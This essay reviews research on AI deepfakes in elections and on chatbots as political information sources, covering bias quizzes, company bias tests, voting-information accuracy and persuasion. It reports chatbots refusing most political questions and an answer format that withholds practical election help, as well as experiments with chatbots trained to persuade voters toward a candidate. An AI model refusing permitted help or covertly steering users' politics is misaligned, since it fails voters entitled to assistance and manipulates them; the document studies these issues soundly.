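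Melconian was less clear. El Trece's *Carlos Melconian y Patricia Bullrich hablaron de los audios comprometedores filtrados* (2023) says that both denied the recordings in a television interview, but when the host asked him whether they were true or false, his quoted reply began with the remark that he had no regular lawyer. Wirtschafter quotes him as saying elsewhere that even if the voice were his, it would mean nothing. Unlike Bullrich, one X user presumed that the audio was authentic, because more than 48 hours had passed without a denial from anyone involved, according to a note kept by Birdwatch Archive (2023).

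Wirtschafter saw the affair as an example of the liar's dividend, the advantage a politician gains by dismissing authentic evidence as fake. That interpretation assumes the recordings were real, which nobody had established when she wrote. But Bullrich could use AI as a defense without proving anything, and this defense would have been much less believable a few years earlier. Wirtschafter also cited a survey experiment in which voters were more likely to support a politician who called a true scandal misinformation. She concluded that AI might do the most harm in cases where no one had used it, and that exaggerating the number of deepfakes would make such denials easier to believe.

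A similar denial spread in the United States in 2024, when a viral post claimed that photos of the crowds at a Kamala Harris event were fake. The Atlantic Council (2024) pointed out that thousands of people had been there and journalists had taken their own pictures. This made the claim easier to disprove than a claim that a leaked private conversation is fake, because few people witness a private conversation.

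### Development, distribution and detection

Wirtschafter divided her recommendations into three stages and admitted weaknesses in each. At the development stage, she wanted AI companies to add watermarks, which are patterns that mark content as AI-generated, and content provenance, which is information attached to a file that records how it was made and edited. But a screenshot can remove provenance information, watermarks are easy to break, and people might mistake content from a model without these features for human work. She also supported laws against deceptive deepfakes of candidates, but warned that a faulty detector could lead officials to treat a true and damaging recording as fake. Another idea was to make users verify their identity before generating images of candidates, though anyone with an open-source model could get around that.

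Her proposals for distribution followed from the Slovak case. She proposed that platforms extend their manipulated-media rules to audio and images, and decide whether the rules also cover misleading edits made without AI. She also proposed that they share a database of file fingerprints. Technology companies already had one for terrorist content. It stores a numerical code for each image or video that a member removes, so other members can find copies without exchanging the file. Both ideas require companies to spend money on moderation, and a growing number of small or decentralized platforms may have little interest in joining.

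To improve detection, Wirtschafter discussed better software, access to platform data for outside researchers, and voter education. Detection software can miss AI-generated content or flag authentic content, and it has to keep up with better generators. She wanted laws that require data access, like the European Union's Digital Services Act, to cover think tanks as well as universities. Voters could learn to look for extra fingers or lip movements that don't match the sound, but she acknowledged that these clues were already unreliable and would become less useful.

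Wirtschafter also proposed a general rule that policy should address the harm content does, not whether someone used AI to make it. AI can also translate voting information or help a poorly funded campaign. Her own proposals do not always follow this rule. For example, a law against AI-generated deepfakes of candidates would not cover an equally deceptive video edited by hand. The report criticizes Meta's policy and discloses that Meta donates to Brookings but had no part in the work.

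### Was the alarm exaggerated?

The evidence from 2024 mostly supports Wirtschafter's view that AI was a small part of the misinformation problem. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, collected studies from several countries. In India, researchers examined 2 million WhatsApp messages and found AI content in fewer than two dozen of the 1,858 that had gone viral. The Alan Turing Institute counted 16 viral cases of AI content in the British general election. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation fact-checkers identified on its platforms during the year's elections. In the United States, the News Literacy Project found AI in about 6% of its examples of misinformation, the same share Wirtschafter had found at PolitiFact before 2024.

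Much of the AI content that circulated was not meant to deceive. In Argentina's 2023 campaign, both main candidates used AI for memes and posters, most of them labeled or obviously artificial. In *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (2025), Drolsbach and Pröllochs improved on Wirtschafter's keyword method by using an LLM to read the notes on tens of thousands of misleading posts on X and pick out those that described AI-generated content. According to Simon and Altay, AI misinformation was more likely than other misinformation to be entertainment and was more positive in tone.

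Simon and Altay think the alarm was wrong because it focused on the supply of misinformation. A person who wants to believe that an election was stolen already has plenty of material, and a real photo with a false caption costs nothing to make. They also cite research showing that political advertising rarely changes votes, although experiments with chatbots have since found larger effects on opinion. Other reviewers reached similar conclusions, including the R Street Institute, whose *AI and the 2024 Election Series Part IV* described AI's effects on the US election as more benign than people had feared.

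But most of these counts, like Wirtschafter's, include only fakes that somebody recognized. Simon and Altay accept that the evidence rules out large, measurable effects but not subtle ones. They argue that if AI had swayed large numbers of voters, the effect would have shown up in polls or turnout. That argument is reasonable for a presidential election but less so for a city council race, which may have no polls. Wirtschafter had warned in 2024 that fakes would be harder to catch in state and local contests. Researchers at CSMaP, a New York University center, later built an archive of political AI content partly to cover such races, as they explained in Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections*. They too thought the public debate had focused too much on the most harmful deepfakes.

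Counts of misinformation also leave out some of the harm. AI-generated sexual images can humiliate a woman and push her out of politics even if every voter knows they are fake. Simon and Altay consider this a more serious problem than deceptive election content. Suspicion is another harm. In a survey cited by Motyl and Gurley in *Don't Let Generative AI Distract Us from the Real Election Risks*, 47% of US voters said they sometimes saw what they thought was AI-generated election content, though some of them were probably looking at real photos.

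### Measuring the effect

Wirtschafter was one of 11 contributors to *Measuring Changes Caused by Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Lai, Nimmo and colleagues, 2025), a paper on why these disputes are so hard to settle. It reviewed 86 articles and reports on the harms of generative AI to the information environment. Over a third expressed fear that generative AI would undermine democratic decision-making, but only nine claimed to measure any impact. All nine were one-off surveys or experiments, for example on whether people could tell AI content from human work.

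The paper, which came out of a workshop at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, lists four things researchers need in order to do better. They need a reliable way to detect AI content and a baseline from before the change. They also need to know whether they are studying a controlled system, such as a hospital, or a sprawling one, such as a democracy, and how to account for everything else that affects the outcome. The Slovak case falls short on nearly all of these. Fact-checkers did identify the clip as a probable fake, but no one had a good baseline of voting intentions, and Slovaks were also reacting to the war, refugees and a collapsed government.

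Lai and colleagues recommend narrower questions. To study false information about polling places, for instance, researchers could ask people who had planned to vote where they looked for directions and whether they ended up at the right place. If AI-generated content had misled them, researchers could count the lost votes. That count would measure one specific harm, though not AI's effect on democracy.

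### What became of the proposals

Some of Wirtschafter's proposals, which many others had also made, progressed quickly. In February 2024, OpenAI, Meta, Google, Microsoft and other companies signed an accord on deceptive AI in elections. The New Republic reported that the accord's seven goals included provenance and detection, and suggested that the attention to AI might be a bigger threat than AI itself. Governments from Brazil to the Philippines passed rules on generative AI in elections (Center for Democracy & Technology, 2025), and the European Commission published guidelines for large platforms.

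The US Congress was slower. In *What does the 2024 election mean for the future of AI governance*, published by Brookings in July 2024, Wirtschafter and Derek Belle counted 298 bills on AI since 2017, 183 of them introduced after ChatGPT's release, but no comprehensive law. Policy therefore rested on President Biden's executive order, which Trump had promised to cancel, and they warned that rules made by one president can disappear under the next. Trump cancelled the order on his first day back in office. It had dealt mainly with the safety of advanced AI systems and federal agencies' own use of AI, and had not banned election deepfakes.

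In April 2024 Meta announced that it would label AI-generated audio and images as well as video, closing the gap that the Slovak clip had exposed. But in January 2025 the company said it would stop using outside fact-checkers, whom it accused of bias, a charge they disputed (*Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media*, 2025). Meta began with the United States and chose user-written notes as the replacement. Wirtschafter had written a year earlier that such systems could work but were not an adequate solution, particularly for AI content that users struggle to recognize.

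Voter education has not made people feel much safer. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) surveyed Californians in the summer of 2025 and found that only 8% were very confident they could tell real content from fake online. That low figure is partly good news, since confidence would be misplaced now that the visible glitches in AI-generated content are disappearing.

Deepfakes kept appearing in elections after 2024. During the 2025 legislative elections in Buenos Aires, fact-checkers exposed fake videos of President Javier Milei and Governor Axel Kicillof criticizing their own governments, according to the OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Spread Political Disinformation in Argentina* (2025). Before the 2026 US midterms, The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026) warned that the danger was growing, even though 2024 was supposed to have been the first AI election.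 The false Talarico video, like the Slovak clip, came late in the campaign and had an unknown effect on the vote.

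## Chatbots as sources of political information, 2025 and 2026

Many people now ask chatbots about politics. In the week before Britain's 2024 election, 13% of eligible voters used one for information about it, according to the Carnegie Endowment. In a US poll from March 2026 that Carnegie cites, 39% said they had used AI to understand politics, including some who did so only rarely. Wirtschafter studied whether chatbots' answers lean left or right. Other researchers have tested whether the answers are accurate and whether they change anyone's mind.

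### Two quizzes for seven chatbots

By 2025 both American parties had complaints about chatbots. Conservatives called them "woke", especially after Google's Gemini generated historically inaccurate images of the Founding Fathers, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only models with "ideological neutrality". Liberals suspected that technology companies were courting the new administration. In late 2025 Brookings published *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, in which Wirtschafter and her colleagues tested whether chatbots had shifted to the right along with Washington, and whether the new conservative chatbots were actually conservative.

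They gave two quizzes designed for people to five mainstream chatbots (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Meta's Llama) and two from conservative social networks, Gab's Arya and Truth Social's Truth Search. The Political Compass Test has 62 statements on subjects from globalization to abortion, and places takers on an economic scale and a social one based on whether they agree or disagree. The Pew Research Center's Political Typology Quiz has 16 questions and a single scale, from "progressive left" to "faith and flag conservative".

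The team copied its prompts from a 2024 analysis by the researcher David Rozado so that it could compare its results with his. The researchers asked each chatbot for its preferences and told it to choose one of the listed answers. They opened a new chat for each question and generated three responses. If a chatbot refused, they repeated the instruction to choose, up to five times. They filled in the quiz with the most common answer, or with the median if all three differed.

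This scoring can hide differences between chatbots. Suppose three chatbots are each asked three times about a statement on public funding for broadcasters, a subject on the Political Compass Test. The first answers "agree" every time. The second answers "strongly disagree", "agree" and "strongly agree", which has a median of "agree". The third refuses four times in each chat, then picks "agree" and explains that it is choosing arbitrarily because the user insists. All three would be entered in the quiz as "agree" and get the same score, although only the first has shown a steady opinion. Wirtschafter and her colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that their method obscures inconsistency, and they published the individual responses.

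### What the chatbots answered

The team found no evidence that mainstream chatbots other than Grok had become meaningfully more conservative. When they answered, they still leaned left, as in earlier research. This finding is based mainly on ChatGPT, Llama and the older Claude Sonnet 4, because Gemini refused every question and Claude Sonnet 4.5, then Anthropic's new model, refused most of them. Sonnet 4 regularly answered and always added context about the debate.

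Grok had moved clearly to the right on the Political Compass Test since the earlier testing. Wirtschafter and her colleagues thought the likely cause was fine-tuning, further training that adjusts how a trained model responds. They pointed to an episode in July 2025, when Grok told a user on X that the biggest threat to Western civilization was "misinformation and disinformation". Elon Musk, whose company makes Grok, called the response idiotic and promised to fix it in the morning. The next day a new version named low birth rates instead.

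Yet Grok came out as an "establishment liberal" on Pew's quiz. The team thought this showed how hard it is to fine-tune a model's politics and how limited the quizzes are. Both points are fair, but the two results don't contradict each other, because a chatbot can move to the right and still be left of center.

Arya was the most conservative chatbot on both quizzes. It rated Democrats 20 and Republicans 70 on a scale from 0 to 100, while nearly all the others gave both parties 50 or declined. Its three responses differed on 42.5% of the questions, compared with the roughly 94% expected from picking at random among four options. It also sometimes garbled the options, producing phrases such as "ly agreeStrong".

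Truth Search, which runs on the AI search service Perplexity, cited only a handful of outlets, all conservative, whatever the question. When the team asked about public broadcasting, only one of the articles Truth Search cited was on the subject. Others covered the Chinese Communist Party and Trump at the United Nations. But it scored as liberal on both scales of the Political Compass Test and as "outsider left" on Pew's quiz. A chatbot's links are therefore weak evidence of its politics, just as links to state media do not show that a chatbot has endorsed propaganda.

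The team wrote that the general lean to the left arises because a plurality of LLM training data comes from Reddit, whose users lean left. The claim about the training data is doubtful, since the leading developers do not publish what they train on.

The companies have since replaced these models, so the scores describe 2025. In June 2026 The Washington Post tested newer ones with its own political questions. Business Today's *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* (2026) reported that ChatGPT still frequently gave left-leaning arguments, while Gemini overwhelmingly gave both sides. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, Grok 4.3 gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but it gave left-leaning answers even more often. Claude Opus 4.8 gave only the left-leaning side 43% of the time and both sides otherwise.

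### The dispute over quizzes

OpenAI argued in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), which describes its own method, that quizzes asking a chatbot to choose between answers such as "agree" and "strongly agree" rarely resemble what people ask. Wirtschafter and her colleagues conceded much of this, calling the quizzes "an imperfect proxy" that they used mainly because most outside researchers did. They also noted that separate questions cannot show how a chatbot behaves over a long conversation. Bing's chatbot, they recalled, had seemed normal in early tests in 2023 and turned erratic only in extended chats. *AI Pandering* (2026) describes a design closer to real use, in which LLMs pose as users with different politics and hold whole conversations with ChatGPT and Grok.

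The companies' own tests are weak in a different way, because outsiders have to trust them. OpenAI used 500 prompts but, as the Brookings team complained, gave little detail on how it wrote them and no way to reproduce the results. The team made a similar complaint about Anthropic, but it does not apply to the test Anthropic released in November 2025, because the company published the prompts, grading instructions and method.

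That test gives a model pairs of requests that take opposite political sides on the same issue, and a second model grades whether it treated them equally. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, two Claude models 95%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%, according to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025). Grok and Claude scored almost the same, though they had behaved very differently on the quizzes. Both results can be accurate, because a model can have opinions of its own and still help users on both sides.

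The results differ most on refusals. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused most of the quiz questions, but Claude models refused only 3 to 5% of the requests in Anthropic's test, according to eWeek's article *Anthropic*. A model's refusal to name a favorite policy is evidently a poor predictor of how it responds when a user wants help with a political argument.

Anthropic's results also depend on the grader. When the company had GPT-5 regrade 250 prompts, the graders disagreed most about Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. Whether that counts as bias depends on how bias is defined, and there is no agreed definition.

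### Recommendations, and their use in the Pentagon dispute

Wirtschafter and her colleagues did not think developers could make a model perfectly neutral. They relied on Stanford researchers' argument that training data contains bias, that users bring their own politics to a conversation, and that even a moderate position is a position. They opposed both building conservative alternatives and yielding to the White House's idea of neutrality. They wanted models to approximate neutrality, for example by declining to answer some questions, presenting all reasonable views or labeling a biased answer.

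Most of the safeguards they encountered failed after one or two repeated requests, although they cited the refusal to rate the parties as one that mostly held. They therefore wanted stronger safeguards, which companies and government buyers would test before use. They also proposed changes to the stage of training in which people rate a model's responses and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of what the raters prefer. Developers would recruit raters with more varied politics and backgrounds, give them fuller guidelines, and test the results with political prompts.

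Finally, they wanted the industry to agree on a standard measure of political bias that outside testers could apply. The mismatch between the quizzes and the companies' tests is a good reason to have one, since a company can now choose the measure on which it does best. But whoever sets the standard would have to decide whether a model should refuse, give both sides or help everyone equally. These goals conflict, since a model that refuses all political requests treats both sides alike but doesn't help either.

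In March 2026 Wirtschafter applied the findings to a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had demanded that Anthropic allow the military to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", and the government designated the company a supply chain risk when it refused. Hegseth and Trump had also attacked the company's politics. In Nextgov's *The Pentagon's 'woke AI' problem* (2026), Wirtschafter called it ironic that the government was blacklisting one of the models that had best avoided taking political positions, while bringing Grok into classified systems without asking for more neutrality.

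She repeated the caveats about quizzes and said that Anthropic had released newer models since her test. Those caveats weaken her argument considerably. Her evidence was that one model would not fill in a questionnaire, and three months later the Post found that a newer Claude model gave one-sided answers to many of its questions. A bias test also could not have settled the contract dispute. She explained in the Brookings podcast *Does the Anthropic–Pentagon feud mean the end of responsible AI?* (2026) that Anthropic objected to letting Claude choose targets for lethal weapons without human involvement. Her comparison with Grok is stronger because it concerns whether the government applied its own rule consistently.

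### Answers to voters' questions

A chatbot with no detectable political leaning can still give a voter the wrong deadline. The quizzes contain no questions about practical matters like deadlines, and the evidence on how chatbots answer them comes from other researchers.

States United, an American nonprofit that works on elections, tested ChatGPT and Google's AI search answers twice. In the autumn of 2025, it collected 497 answers for voters in six states and found factual errors in 8.2% of ChatGPT's and 6.9% of Google's. In January and February 2026, it collected 402 answers, nearly all about Arizona, Michigan and Pennsylvania, and found no factual errors, according to States United's *AI and Elections* (2026).

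Google's improvement may be partly due to a change in the format of its answers. Midway through the second round, Google began to answer many election questions with a nine-word introduction and a list of links, a format that makes almost no claims that could be wrong. All 79 answers that the researchers collected through an account with a history of election-skeptic browsing took this form. The fall in ChatGPT's error rate is better evidence of improved accuracy, though the second round covered fewer states.

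Many accurate answers were incomplete. ChatGPT left out declared candidates in 88.9% of its answers about races for governor. Arizona was the hardest case, with at least nine candidates and filing still open. ChatGPT mentioned the state's official election site in 88% of its answers about polling places, presumably because it doesn't have the voter's address, but in only about a third of its other answers.

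Google's summaries had mentioned an official site 56% of the time, and the lists of links had no text in which to recommend one. This is a cost of the refusals that Wirtschafter favored as one safeguard. Her proposal concerned political opinions, but a company that applies it to everything about elections also withholds help with registration. (States United asked Google's AI why the format had changed and received an answer about accuracy and making money. A model's account of its developer's motives is not much evidence.)

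The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism and disinformation, ran a harder test in June 2026. One of its researchers, Peter Benzoni, had worked with Wirtschafter on the study of podcasts about Ukraine. For *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) asked six models 20 questions about each of ten states, in English and Spanish, for a total of 2,400 answers. For each state, 15 questions resembled what voters ask and five pushed a false or misleading claim. The researchers deliberately chose states with recent rule changes, lawsuits or past controversies.

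On the ordinary questions in English, 71% of the answers were accurate and complete. Another 16% had the main point right but left out something that could lead a voter to make a mistake, and 12% were outdated or wrong. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best, at 89%, followed by Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash at 84%. The other four, from Anthropic, xAI, DeepSeek and Meta, scored between 61% and 66%. Meta's model twice gave the wrong date for Election Day.

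Some of these errors would do more damage than others. Every model said in at least one language that Pennsylvania could reject a mail ballot solely because the voter had misdated the envelope, although a court had ruled that out in 2025. A voter who believed this would just take extra care with the date. But five of the six models said Arizona voters had five business days after the election to fix a signature problem, when the 2026 limit was five calendar days. With the election on Tuesday, November 3, a voter who relied on that answer could be two days late.

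In Spanish, the share of accurate and complete answers fell to 55%. Most of the decline came from omissions rather than false statements, even though the Spanish answers were about as long as the English ones. When asked whether people in a given state could vote by mail, the models answered fully and correctly 42% of the time in Spanish, 35 percentage points less than in English.

The models were better at resisting false claims. They refuted the claims in 91% of the misleading questions in English and endorsed them in only 4 of 300 cases. By comparison, NPR and NewsGuard found a refutation rate of three-quarters for foreign propaganda. De la Fuente and colleagues attributed the models' performance partly to the amount of journalism and fact-checking on well-known fraud stories. Five of the six models failed to refute a less concrete claim about ballot collection in North Carolina. The models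 may therefore do worse on a new or local rumor, as several chatbots did with the false Talarico video.

ISD asked each question only once, so small differences between models mean little. It queried five of the models through developers' interfaces rather than the apps that voters use, and entered the questions for Meta's model by hand.

Forum AI tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok in May 2026 and got a much more alarming result. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reported that 90% of their answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, but the share with at least one factual error was nearly 36%. That is three times ISD's figure for outdated or wrong answers, compared with zero for States United, though the tests covered different questions. States United checked basic facts against official sites, ISD picked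 places where the rules were changing, and Forum AI asked about the news more broadly. Voters can probably trust a current chatbot for the date of a primary, but the election office is a safer source on how to fix a rejected ballot.

Unlike these tests, a British experiment compared chatbots with what voters would have found on their own. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025) found that people who researched political issues with a chatbot came to believe more true statements and fewer false ones, to the same extent as people who searched the web themselves. The experiment did not cover voting procedures, where one missing detail can make someone lose their vote.

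### Changing people's views

Wirtschafter and her colleagues worried about politicized chatbots partly because research had shown that chatbots can persuade. The evidence for this has grown stronger. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes an experiment in which more than 2,000 participants talked with a chatbot that favored either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. After about six minutes, the pro-Harris chatbot had moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a scale of support, which does not mean that 3.9% of them switched sides.

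But the researchers used chatbots trained to favor a candidate, whereas Wirtschafter and her colleagues only asked chatbots for their preferences. So the experiment does not show whether the milder lean measured by a quiz would change anyone's mind. It gives more reason to worry about who can train a chatbot to argue for a candidate than about the opinions a chatbot gives by default.
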